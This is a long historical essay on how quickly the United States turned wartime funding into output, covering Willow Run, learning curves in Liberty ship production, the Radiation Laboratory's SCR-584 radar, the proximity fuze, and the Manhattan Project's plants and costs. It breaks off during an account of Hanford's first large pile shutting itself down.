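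That changeover did not interrupt production, partly because car makers were used to bringing out a new model every year. Ford had more trouble with the B-24. It had equipped Willow Run with the same kind of expensive, specialized tools it used for cars. Those tools pay off over a long run of identical products, but each change to the bomber could make some of them useless.

A plant's highest monthly output can also understate its capacity. By 1943 the 16 American tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the Army had cut its requirements, and four of the plants closed by the end of the year. The Detroit plant averaged 551 tanks a month in 1943, well below its December record. If the Army had still wanted 1,000 a month, the plant might have reached that figure, and its lead time to full rate would look longer than 28 months.

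Even the tank plant became mainly a final assembly plant, with parts arriving from more than 700 suppliers. A missing part could hold up a finished hull. Wanek reports that in November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks kept more than 10,000 tanks from being finished on time. Converted car factories were more useful for making components, which the large new plants then assembled.

### The learning curve

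Aircraft engineers had noticed before the war that the learning curve followed a fairly regular pattern, with each airframe taking fewer hours than the ones before it. The usual formula is:

L(n) = L(1) × n^(−b)

Here L(1) is the labour needed for the first unit, L(n) is the labour for the nth, and b sets how quickly the labour falls. Under this formula, each doubling of cumulative output cuts labour per unit by the same percentage. If the cut is 20 percent, 2^(−b) equals 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

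Suppose that the first ship from a yard takes 1,000 units of labour.

| Ship | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 |
| 2nd | 800 |
| 4th | 640 |
| 8th | 512 |
| 16th | 410 |
| 32nd | 328 |
| 64th | 262 |
| 128th | 210 |

The ninth ship takes about half as much labour as the first, but the yard has to reach the 75th before the labour halves again. Gains therefore slow as the run goes on, even though each doubling of output cuts the labour per ship by the same percentage. A long run of one design also saves more labour than several short runs, because switching to a new design undoes at least some of the gains.

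The formula is based on units produced, so a factory cannot start moving along the curve until production begins. At Willow Run, this would have been about 19 months after the go-ahead. Progress along the curve can explain why output rose quickly after that, but it could not shorten the wait for the plant.

### Liberty ships

The standard example of wartime learning is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship that American yards built to a common design. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took about eight months from keel laying in April 1941 to delivery at the end of December. The average in 1943, when the program was at its best, is usually given as about six weeks. Naval Gazing's blog post *Liberty Ships Part 3* puts deliveries that year at an average of 3.4 ships a day.

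The shorter build time mattered because each yard had a limited number of places to work on ships. If each ship takes six weeks, delivering 3.4 a day requires building or fitting out about 143 at once. If every ship had still taken eight months, the same 143 places would have delivered about one ship every two days.

The size of the drop in build time suggests that something besides practice was also at work. Under a 20 percent learning curve, a yard that took 245 days to build its first ship would need to build about 240 ships before it could finish one in 42 days. The program's 18 yards built about 2,700 ships, an average of 150 each. Yards could learn from each other, so an average yard might have needed to build fewer than 240 itself.

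Part of the answer is that a yard can finish a ship in fewer days by putting more people on it, even if the total hours of labour stay the same. Build time was also counted from the laying of the keel, and the yards increasingly welded large sections together before then, so the count left out a growing share of the work. Naval Gazing notes that much of the work took place well inland from the water. Ships did leave the slipway faster, but the fall from eight months to six weeks exaggerates the reduction in the time needed to build one.

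### How much of it was practice?

Labour hours give a better test than days because they still count work moved away from the slipway. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to compile data on yard investment and ship quality that earlier estimates lacked. He found that including investment changes the estimated rate of learning. He also found evidence that the yards achieved part of the measured rise in productivity at the expense of quality.

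The imaginary yard illustrates why capital makes such a difference. Its eighth ship took 512 units of labour against 1,000 for the first, which looks like 20 percent learning per doubling. But if the yard installed new cranes in the meantime, and the cranes alone would have cut the labour to 800, then practice accounts only for the fall from 800 to 512, or about 14 percent for each of the three doublings.

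The error grows when somebody uses the curve to plan. With 20 percent learning, the 64th ship should take 262 units of labour. At 14 percent, with no more new cranes, it takes about 328, a quarter more than planned. These numbers are invented, and the real split between practice and investment would differ from yard to yard. But the problem is general, because cumulative output, investment and the passage of time all rose together during the war, and a calculation that includes only output attributes the effects of all three to output.

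The yards had plenty of equipment. Naval Gazing describes dozens of rolling cranes, extensive workshops and huge storage areas at a typical one. Managers may well have learned from experience where a crane would help most, in which case no calculation can fully separate the effects of experience and investment. Even so, a yard with that experience but no money for the crane would have gained much less.

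The quality of the ships is harder to judge. Some wartime welded ships developed cracks that spread across the welded joints. Naval Gazing attributes the cracking mainly to design flaws, made worse by poor welding, and says that small design changes essentially fixed it. On this account, haste in the yards was only part of the cause, so the cracks only partly count against the productivity figures. But labour hours per ship don't measure quality, so any hours a yard saved by welding carelessly would be counted as learning.

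Shipbuilders may still have learned from experience. In *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of the learning curve for the B-17 bomber, Mishina regards whether a firm learns at all as a question of semantics. For a mobilization, it is more useful to know where the improvement comes from and how much of it a government can speed up. Landon-Lane and Rockoff credited long production runs with most of the merchant shipyards' productivity gains after mid-1943. Thompson's results are a reason to be cautious about that explanation too, unless investment in the yards had largely stopped by then.

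Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, allowed for differences in what the shipyards were building and found that they forgot much less of what they had learned than some earlier studies had reported, and possibly nothing. Those studies had concluded that the yards forgot quickly, which would mean that a yard had to keep producing at a high rate to stay efficient. If Thompson is right, a state that pauses production for a few months may lose less than it fears, at least if the yard and its organization stay in place.

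Thompson's work on capital shows that practice alone did not make wartime production fast. A government in a hurry can pay for cranes and workshops before the first ship is finished, whereas experience comes only from building ships. But the equipment has its own lead time, so a government that orders it only after the first ships prove slow to build will have to wait for it while the yards gain experience.

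## The MIT Radiation Laboratory and the proximity fuze

American scientists began to mobilize in June 1940, the month the Army adopted its Munitions Program. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) had eight members, no factories to convert, and a list of things the armed forces could not yet do, such as aim a gun at a bomber hidden by cloud. Two of its best-known products were microwave radar and the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell as it passes near a target. Both took years to reach fighting units in quantity, but the radar spent most of that time in engineering and manufacture, while the fuze spent more of it in the laboratory.

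### How the NDRC and OSRD worked

The NDRC decided at its first meeting to pay universities and companies for research instead of running its own laboratories. Outside agriculture, the federal government had hardly ever done this. That summer the NDRC surveyed universities and listed their facilities, staff and current research so it could choose contractors quickly. It preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. Gross and Sampat calculate that contractors in ten states received 90 percent of the money.

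Most of the useful projects began in the NDRC's small specialist sections, where civilian scientists met officers who knew the military problem. The section drafted a plan that listed the cost, duration and possible contractors. The NDRC voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Vannevar Bush, its chairman, made the final decision. The contractor then received a letter of intent and usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and both sides understood that the NDRC would extend them if the work went well. Each contract specified the problem and a date for the final report, and the researchers chose the method.

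Patents were harder to settle, because the original terms let the NDRC alone decide who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign. After long negotiations, the NDRC agreed that companies could patent what they invented, while the government received a free licence for military use. The original terms stayed in force for large university laboratories that relied on government equipment and staff. In *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2020) conclude that these terms prevented patent owners from holding up the transfer of new devices to manufacturers.

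When nobody could tell which method would work, the NDRC often paid for several at once. If three approaches each have a 50 percent chance of succeeding within a year, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. The gain is smaller if the approaches share a weakness, such as needing the same missing component. Rival projects can also discourage investment. Some companies reportedly hesitated to build penicillin plants because OSRD might find a way to synthesize the drug.

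The NDRC's original job was to show that a device was practical, and the armed forces would then develop and manufacture it. This left a gap between the laboratory and the factory. OSRD, which absorbed the NDRC in June 1941, could also pay for development. One of its offices looked for manufacturers to build small batches, from a single radar to thousands of rockets, for field tests. OSRD also learned to send scientists with the equipment, because military testers sometimes misused it or drew the wrong conclusions.

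OSRD eventually spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. Some of the disputes within the organization were about radar. Two divisions had a claim to using radar for aiming guns, and OSRD settled one such dispute with a joint project and another by Bush's order.

### The magnetron and the rooftop set

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. To aim a gun, it also needs a narrow beam, and the width of the beam depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna:

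beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

The Army's existing gun radar, the SCR-268, used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. At that wavelength, a beam 4 degrees wide requires an antenna about 26 metres across. At 10 centimetres, a 1.8-metre dish produces the same beam and fits on a trailer. An aircraft can carry a smaller dish.

In the summer of 1940, an NDRC group under Alfred Loomis, a wealthy man with a private laboratory, looked for a way to generate such short waves. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which inherited many of the wartime staff, the group found no source with enough power. In September a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought one to the United States, the cavity magnetron, a tube that physicists at the University of Birmingham had recently invented. *Camp Evans-developed radar key at Anzio, Italy* (Carl, 2004) describes it as 1,000 times more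 powerful than any earlier device. Britain could not make as many magnetrons as it needed and shared the secret partly to get American help with production. American laboratories had working copies within weeks.

Loomis's group and the British visitors spent about three weeks planning a research program. According to ibiblio, the program's first three projects were a radar for night fighters, a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to host the work, though its president worried about the effect on the campus. About 20 scientists started on 10 November 1940, several months before the NDRC and MIT completed their contract. They called the place the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think it was doing nuclear physics.

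By December the laboratory had a crude set with two dishes on the roof of an MIT building, and in January 1941 it was testing radar from there. In February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The first flight was in March, six months after the magnetron arrived and four months after the laboratory opened.

The laboratory grew to between 3,500 and 4,000 people and developed more than 100 radar systems. MIT News credits it with building $1.5 billion worth of radar, but that figure must refer to what industry built to its designs. The laboratory's spending peaked in 1945 at just under $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and five years at that rate would total only about $240 million.

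### The SCR-584

The laboratory's gun-aiming project led to the SCR-584, a radar that could follow an aircraft automatically. Its beam pointed slightly to one side of the dish's centre line and rotated around it. If the aircraft was off that line, the echo grew stronger and weaker with each rotation, and motors moved the dish until the echo was steady. The M9 gun director, a computer from Bell Telephone Laboratories, used the radar's readings to predict where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived, and could aim four guns at once.

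A prototype radar was running by April 1941. On 31 May, less than seven months after the laboratory opened, it accurately tracked a light aircraft, with a camera in place of the guns. The scientists then took about six months to build a truck-mounted version, the XT-1. According to Carl, Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport of the Radiation Laboratory brought it to the Army at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Troops first used the production version, the SCR-584, in battle 26 months later, at Anzio on the Italian coast in February 1944.

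| Period | Length | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 to April 1942 | 4 months | Army trials; demonstration with the gun director; order for more than 1,200 sets |
| April 1942 to May 1943 | 13 months | Redesign to military specifications; preparation for manufacture; first production set |
| May 1943 to February 1944 | 9 months | Approval tests; correction of faults; delivery to units |

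The Army saw the complete system on 1 April 1942 and ordered it the next day. It could hardly have judged the system much earlier, because the radar was of limited use without Bell's gun director. An order in the summer of 1941 might have brought factories in sooner, but they would have tooled up for a design that still had to change.

Manufacturing took much longer than the scientists had expected. They had thought a company could just copy a laboratory model. Few companies had the skills or equipment to make microwave radar, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test equipment and help with special tools. Companies sent engineers to the Radiation Laboratory to learn how the radar worked, and built prototypes before they set up production lines. Meanwhile, the Army was still changing its requirements. It approved revised requirements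 for the SCR-584 at the end of December 1942, almost nine months after it had ordered the radar.

Part of the last nine months was spent fixing faults and checking quality. InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* reproduces a secret Army report from August 1943, when the first production sets from General Electric and Westinghouse were still in approval tests. Radiation Laboratory staff had gone to the General Electric plant and found that a tube in several receivers was producing unwanted oscillations. The proposed fix was to add a small resistor and reroute a wire. The Army's engineers also wanted to test one new set from each manufacturer every month until November, to make sure later sets performed as well as the first.

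The engineers did not intend to delay deliveries until every test was complete. The August report announces a 5,000-hour trial of a later version at eight hours a day, which would take 625 days and run into the spring of 1945. The engineers expected reports from troops in the field long before then. Some historical accounts blame bureaucratic problems for the delay between the first production set and Anzio, and the August report covers too little to rule that out.

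The Navy's experience suggests that the Army might have gone faster. The Navy had a prototype of its own version of the radar aboard the aircraft carrier *Lexington* in March 1943, and production sets were operating on two other carriers by October, four months before Anzio. But a few carriers needed far fewer sets than the Army's anti-aircraft units, so a short production run could meet the Navy's first needs.

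The total number of SCR-584s is uncertain. Carl writes that industry received orders for more than 2,000. FortWiki's *SCR 584* gives 3,825, with 1,275 each from Westinghouse, Chrysler and General Electric. The identical figures look like one order counted three times, especially since the Army report names only General Electric and Westinghouse as makers of complete sets.

The radar finally arrived at a fortunate time. The Germans had captured an SCR-268 and built jammers against it, which left the troops at Anzio exposed to air attack. *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, a history page by the American Physical Society, reports that the new radar caught the Germans unprepared. Carl goes further and calls it a "Luftwaffe killer", but he ran the museum on the site where the Army had engineered it. Neither account includes an estimate of how many aircraft the guns would have shot down without it.

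### Radars that reached users sooner

During the March 1941 flight, scientists testing a radar for night fighters found that it could also detect ships and surfaced submarines. The laboratory developed a search set from this radar and built the early sets largely by hand. By the spring of 1942, about 17 months after the laboratory opened, a small number of Army B-18 bombers were using these sets to hunt submarines off the American coast.

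The search set took less time to field than the SCR-584, mainly because even a handful was useful. The sets went into existing aircraft, and scientists could maintain them in person. Ordinary soldiers had to be able to operate an anti-aircraft radar in a muddy field. FortWiki gives the SCR-584's weight as 10 tons and reports that 13 men needed two hours to set it up for approximate readings and another four hours to align it properly.

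Building radar sets by hand did not remove the wait for mass production. MIT Lincoln Laboratory credits airborne search radar with turning the tide against the U-boats, and contrasts the 117 Allied ships sunk in November 1942 with nine in September and October 1943 combined. Aircraft with this kind of radar destroyed 25 U-boats in those two months, almost three years after the Radiation Laboratory opened. The comparison starts from an exceptionally bad month and attributes to radar what codebreaking, more escort ships and longer-range aircraft contributed. Many of the aircraft carried British-built sets.

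Even copying a proven foreign design took more than a year. In November 1940 the British demonstrated their Mark IV night-fighter radar in an American plane at Wright Field in Ohio. The Army was impressed and arranged at once for an American copy, the SCR-540, which used the older 1.5-metre wavelength and needed no new science. Western Electric did not deliver it until 1942, and according to ibiblio its first confirmed combat kill came on 19 April 1943, 29 months after the demonstration. The delivery date is the better measure of lead time, because the date of a first kill depends partly on when enemy bombers appear.

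### The proximity fuze

An anti-aircraft gunner without a proximity fuze had to guess when the shell would reach the target and set a timer before firing. An error of a tenth of a second could make the shell explode tens of metres from the aircraft. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in the nose of the shell. Its signal bounced off the aircraft, and the reflection changed as the shell approached. When the change was large enough, a switch set off the explosive.

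British scientists had worked on the idea and discussed it with the Americans during the Tizard mission. The American project began in August 1940, shortly before the mission arrived, in an NDRC group called Section T under the physicist Merle Tuve. Its main problem was making the glass tubes and the battery strong enough to survive a shock of roughly 20,000 times the force of gravity when the gun fired, and then the rapid spin of the shell. Section T had to fire large numbers of test shells and redesign the parts that broke.

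Histories of the program usually treat a firing test in January 1942 as the turning point, because about half of the fuzes worked. The test came 17 months after the program began, while the radar scientists had needed less than seven months to track an aircraft. In August 1942 the cruiser *Cleveland* used the fuze to shoot down target drones, and on 5 January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese plane with it in the Pacific. The fuze therefore reached combat about 12 months after the successful firing test, while the SCR-584 took 26 months after the truck model.

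The two devices were difficult at different stages. Radar components could sit safely on a laboratory bench, but the complete system was large and complicated to manufacture and operate. The fuze was hard to get working, but once it worked, it fitted shells for guns the Navy already had, and crews needed little new training. Even a fuze that failed half the time was a large improvement, while a radar that unreliable could leave a gun battery blind during an attack.

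Factories eventually made about 22 million proximity fuzes, but for much of the war Allied commanders did not allow gunners to fire them where the enemy might recover an unexploded one. Ships could use them over the sea, but the Army first fired them in a European land battle in December 1944, 23 months after the *Helena* used them. Commanders chose this part of the delay to keep the fuze secret, so faster production could not have shortened it.

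The fuze, the SCR-584 and the gun director were used together in the summer of 1944 against the V-1 flying bombs that Germany launched at London. The radar and the fuze began reaching the British defences in large numbers in June. In the first week after the guns moved to the coast, they destroyed 17 percent of the flying bombs that entered their zone, and by the last week of August, 74 percent. The number of shells needed to destroy each bomb fell from about 2,500 to 100. The equipment probably deserves much of the credit, but the crews were also gaining practice against a target that flew in a straight line at a steady speed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead credits the Radiation Laboratory's early-warning radar with defeating the V-1.

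### How long each stage took

In the next table, lead times start in November 1940 for radar, when the Radiation Laboratory opened, and in August 1940 for the fuze. The prototype dates are March 1941 for the search radar's flight, May 1941 for the SCR-584's tracking test and January 1942 for the fuze's firing test. The dates for wide use are autumn 1943 for the search radar, June 1944 for the SCR-584 and 1943–44 for the fuze.

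| Device | Working prototype | First use by fighting units | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne search radar | 4 months | about 17 months | about 3 years |
| SCR-584 | 7 months | 39 months | 43 months |
| Proximity fuze | 17 months | 29 months | 3 to 4 years |

The times to a prototype differ by a factor of four, but all three devices took roughly three to four years to come into wide use. This is close to the lead time of ordinary munitions, which peaked 41 months after funding began. Three successful projects are a small sample, and the dates for wide use are approximate, but the similarity suggests that manufacturing capacity and training accounted for much of the lead time.

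Faster laboratory work would therefore have brought the SCR-584 into service only a little sooner. If the scientists had reached the tracking test in half the time and the later stages had taken just as long, the radar would have arrived at Anzio about three months earlier. Halving the time from the Army's order to the first production set would have saved more than six months.

### Did the laboratory start from nothing?

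Two months before it opened, the Radiation Laboratory had no building of its own, no permanent staff and no magnetron. This makes its first flight look like an extraordinary achievement by a new organization. The APS history reinforces this impression by stating that radar began to flourish only after the laboratory was founded.

Radar was already well developed in Britain. A chain of coastal stations had guided British fighters during that summer's air battles. The Tizard mission brought blueprints and prototypes of other equipment along with the magnetron. One of its members, Edward Bowen, had led British work on airborne radar and stayed to help the Americans. The laboratory could therefore avoid many of the mistakes the British had made.

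The United States also had its own radar. The Signal Corps showed a crude version of the SCR-268 to the secretary of war on 26 May 1937, according to Susan Thompson's *Radar demonstration transforms the Army* (2025). Radio Age (1941), the house magazine of the electronics company RCA, traces the firm's research on locating ships and planes by radio to 1932 and reports that Navy ships carried RCA radar from 1940. The magazine was promoting its owner, but the Navy's early use of radar is not in doubt. On the morning the XT-1 reached Fort Monmouth, an older Army radar in Hawaii detected the Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor, but the officers who received the warning did not act on it.

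The laboratory's innovation was turning a new tube into complete microwave systems. The seven months it took to track an aircraft automatically is a fair measure of that work, but it understates how long radar takes to invent. The Army waited almost seven years after the Signal Corps demonstration in 1937 for the radar it used at Anzio.

The older SCR-268 also provides a rough peacetime comparison. It entered service in 1940, about three years after the demonstration, when the Army had very little money. The SCR-584 took two years to go from its tracking test to the first production set, and 33 months to go from that test to its first battle. These figures may understate the effect of wartime money and urgency, because the SCR-584 was far more complex and the Army wanted more than a thousand of them.

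## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs. It spent most of its money on factories to make the bombs' explosive, which did not yet exist in usable quantity anywhere. The makers of radar and the proximity fuze, by contrast, could work largely with materials that industry already supplied.

An atomic bomb works by fission. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a suitable atom, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the material is in one place, an amount called a critical mass, the reaction sustains itself and can grow into an explosion. Two materials looked suitable, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate the two.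 Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, which the scientists called a pile.

### From the Einstein letter to the Trinity test

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that recent research on uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He believed the German government was supporting such research and urged the United States to do the same. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped him draft the letter. The table lists the main steps from the letter to Trinity, the test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The dates come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history. Lead times run from calendar month to calendar month.

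| Date | Step | Months to Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt | 71 |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Vannevar Bush to find out quickly whether a bomb is possible | 45 |
| August 1942 | The Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | 35 |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | 31 |
| February 1943 | Construction of the first production plant begins at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 29 |
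| November 1943 | An experimental pile starts up at Oak Ridge | 20 |
| July 1944 | The Los Alamos laboratory gives up the plutonium gun | 12 |
| September 1944 | The first large pile starts up at Hanford, Washington | 10 |
| February 1945 | Hanford's first plutonium reaches Los Alamos | 5 |

Trinity was a test, so the first usable output was the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Measuring to Hiroshima instead of Trinity adds a month to each lead time.

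The best date for the funded start is 28 December 1942, when Roosevelt approved $500 million and the construction of full-scale plants. The lead time to the first usable bomb was therefore 32 months. In October 1941 Roosevelt had told Bush not to go beyond research and development without asking him again, and in August 1942 the new Army district still lacked a production site and a high priority rating. Gosling argues, however, that no single decision created the project, because each approval followed from earlier ones.

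The choice of starting date also had a political use. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, officials sometimes stressed the continuity between the early research and the later weapons program because fear of the Nazis was easier to defend than the motives of the later stages. Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, describes scientists gathering at Los Alamos in early 1943 for what they believed was a desperate race with Germany, but Gosling concludes that the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

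### Why the first two years produced so little

Roosevelt first responded to Einstein's letter by appointing a small committee on uranium. In February 1940 the government provided its first money, $6,000, for experiments at Columbia University, where Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi were trying to start a chain reaction in natural uranium. Universities did most of the early work, and private foundations paid for most of it.

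Physicists also had good reasons to doubt that a bomb was possible. By March 1940 they had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope in natural uranium that split when hit by slow neutrons. This made a nuclear power source plausible. But a bomb needs fast neutrons, because a slower reaction might blow the metal apart before much of it had split. Nobody could test fast fission without a sample rich in uranium-235, and one of the laboratory instruments then available would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram.

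Bush took over the uranium work in June 1940, and in 1941 he asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. In May the reviewers predicted radioactive material that could be dropped on an enemy by 1943, a pile to power ships in three or four years, and a bomb at an unknown date, certainly not before 1945. In a second review in July, the reviewers could not promise any immediate applications. They were right that a bomb would not be ready before 1945, but they had given Bush no reason to spend large sums on the work during a war.

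A few days after the second review, Bush received a draft report from a British committee code-named MAUD. The committee had concluded that pure uranium-235 would sustain a fast reaction, that about ten kilograms would make a bomb, and that existing aircraft could carry it. It thought a bomb could be ready in about two years. It based these conclusions on calculations by Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists who had worked on the problem in 1940 and 1941.

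Bush now had an estimate of the bomb's size, a method for making the uranium and a projected completion date before the war was likely to end. He went to Roosevelt in October without waiting for the Academy's third review, which broadly agreed with the British when it arrived in November.

The MAUD committee was right that a bomb was possible but wrong about much else. The first bomb came four years after the committee's report. The committee recommended only one method of producing the material for it and rejected two others that proved essential. The American reviewers badly underestimated the cost of separating enough uranium, which they put at $50–100 million. The three separation plants eventually cost about $1 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

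Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear physics laboratory at Berkeley, complained in early 1941 that the uranium committee was too slow. More money in 1940 could have paid for more experiments, but there was no plant design ready for the government to build. An earlier and better American calculation of the critical mass would probably have helped more, and might have brought the decision forward by up to a year. Peierls and Frisch made theirs without a sample of uranium-235. For security reasons, Bush had barred foreign-born scientists from the American committee in 1940, which kept out both Fermi and Szilard. He brought Fermi in to lead the theoretical work after the MAUD report.

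### Parallel routes to the material

OSRD ran the project first, with about 100 research contracts by Gross and Sampat's count. It transferred the work to the Army in stages until mid-1943. In May 1942 OSRD's scientific leaders compared four ways of making bomb material. They found no clear favourite, so they recommended pursuing all four. The table includes a fifth method, liquid thermal diffusion, which the project adopted later.

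| Route | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25 plant) | Uranium gas passes through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, and lighter molecules get through more easily | Still had no good barrier in mid-1944; supplied slightly enriched uranium in 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12 plant) | A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and lighter ones bend more | Made the weapon-grade uranium |
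| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder throws heavier gas molecules outward | Cancelled in November 1942 after models kept breaking down |
| Liquid thermal diffusion (S-50 plant) | Lighter molecules collect near the hot wall of a tall pipe | Rejected in 1940, revived in 1944 |
| Plutonium production (Hanford) | A pile turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, which a chemical plant extracts | Supplied the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs |

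No uranium enrichment plant worked well enough on its own, so the Army engineers used the plants together. The thermal and gaseous diffusion plants raised the proportion of uranium-235 a little, and the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, raised it the rest of the way. The early enrichment reduced the work left for Y-12, so even a disappointing plant could contribute. This benefit differs from the usual argument for parallel routes, which is that one may succeed if the others fail.

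Thermal diffusion shows the risk of rejecting a method too early. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, heard about the method again in 1942 and decided it would take too long. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, kept developing it without the Manhattan Project. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, pointed out that Abelson's method could provide feed for Y-12. The Army built a plant with 2,142 columns, more than twenty times as many as Abelson's, and finished it by about March 1945. It was quick to build partly because K-25's power plant could already supply the steam.

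### Building before the science was settled

In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the project. He told the scientists that a wrong decision was better than none, and in October he gave the Chicago laboratory a week to settle on a pile design. Its director, Arthur Compton, chose a large pile cooled by helium. In February 1943 DuPont, which was to build the pile, decided that water cooling would be easier.

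On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building plutonium facilities. The next day, Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. It ran at half a watt, and engineers could learn little from it about designing a production pile, which would need cooling, shielding and remote controls. The chemists faced an even larger jump in scale, because they had to scale up their method for extracting plutonium about a billion times.

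Y-12 carried a similar risk, because workers broke ground on 18 February 1943, a month before the designers settled the plans. Groves wanted the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets and vacuum tanks, to run by 1 July. When the operators tested it that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down in December. The first four racetracks did not operate together until April 1944, four months late.

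This was at-risk production on an unusual scale, since the project was building factories for processes that had barely worked in a laboratory. In November 1942 its leaders had decided to skip pilot plants, the small factories that normally test a process before full-scale construction. A pilot plant would probably have revealed some of Y-12's faults, but it would also have taken time. The experimental pile at Oak Ridge, which DuPont insisted on keeping as a small-scale test for Hanford, took nine months from ground-breaking to its first chain reaction. A nine-month wait for a pilot plant might well have delayed Y-12 more than the breakdowns did.

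Gaseous diffusion was even riskier, because construction of K-25's main building began in September 1943, before anyone had made a good enough barrier for the plant. The Army had cut back the plant's role that summer and doubled the planned size of Y-12. Groves also ordered a crash program to develop the barrier so that the finished plant would not stand idle.

Groves obtained a higher priority rating for materials within two days of taking over. Y-12 needed so much copper for its magnet coils that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. The project was still short of electronic tubes, generators and skilled workers.

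The project could have such a high priority because it took up only a small share of the war economy. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts its cost at a little under 1 percent of American spending on the war. Giving all the ordinary munitions programs the same priority would have made priorities inflation worse.

### Spending and workers

Monthly spending shows how slowly the project could absorb money. The next table is based on figures that Stan Norris posted in a comment on Wellerstein's article, copied from *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, from The President and the Bomb, says readers should treat the book as a first draft. Hewlett and Anderson had access to classified files, but government officials could change their text. Officials had little obvious reason to alter the monthly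 totals.

| Period | Spending | Highest month |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 1942 | $16 million | August, $15 million transferred to OSRD |
| 1943 | $345 million | November, $68 million |
| 1944 | $939 million | August, $111 million |
| January–July 1945 | $411 million | May, $69 million |
| August–December 1945 | $199 million | October, $59 million |

Roosevelt approved the plants and $500 million in spending in December 1942. The project spent only $2 million the next month, and its total spending did not pass $500 million until March 1944, 15 months after the approval. Monthly spending peaked in August 1944, almost a year before the Trinity test. Early progress was therefore limited by how quickly engineers could turn incomplete research into orders and construction.

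Most of the money went into plants, as Brookings' estimates of costs through the end of 1945 show.

| Part of the project | Cost through 1945 |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic plant | $478 million |
| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion plant | $16 million |
| Oak Ridge: headquarters and utilities | $156 million |
| Oak Ridge: Clinton Laboratories, including the experimental pile | $27 million |
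| Hanford | $390 million |
| Special operating materials | $103 million |
| Los Alamos | $74 million |
| Other research and development | $70 million |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for more than four-fifths of the roughly $1.9 billion spent by then. Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories and other research accounted for about 9 percent. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs.

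The project's contractor workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up the Manhattan District. Construction workers made up most of the early growth. Their numbers peaked in early 1944, and running the plants then became the main task. Wellerstein's graph shows a couple of thousand employees at most at Los Alamos and its related sites, but it covers only contractors and so leaves out the technicians the Army had drafted.

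The project had to recruit more people than it employed at its peak. Turnover among construction workers averaged 20 percent a month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. At the Hanford rate, keeping 10,000 people on site for a year would take 24,000 replacements. Workers left because of illness, other jobs and poor living conditions, among other reasons. Monthly turnover among plant operators at Oak Ridge was only 6.6 percent.

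Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945. He did not have exact records, so he assumed an average replacement rate of about 17 percent a month. He also treated each hire as a different person, so anyone who left and came back counts twice. Even so, the project may have employed nearly 1 percent of the American labour force at some point, compared with about 0.2 percent at its peak.

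### The Hanford pile that shut itself down

Hanford's first large pile, B, took about a year to build. Workers broke ground for its water plant in August 1943 and began the pile in February 1944. Fermi loaded the first piece of uranium on 13 September, and loading and measurements took another two weeks.

Shortly after midnight on 27 September, the pile began running at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction. After about three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the next day the reaction had stopped. By the following morning it had started again. The power returned to its earlier level and then fell again.

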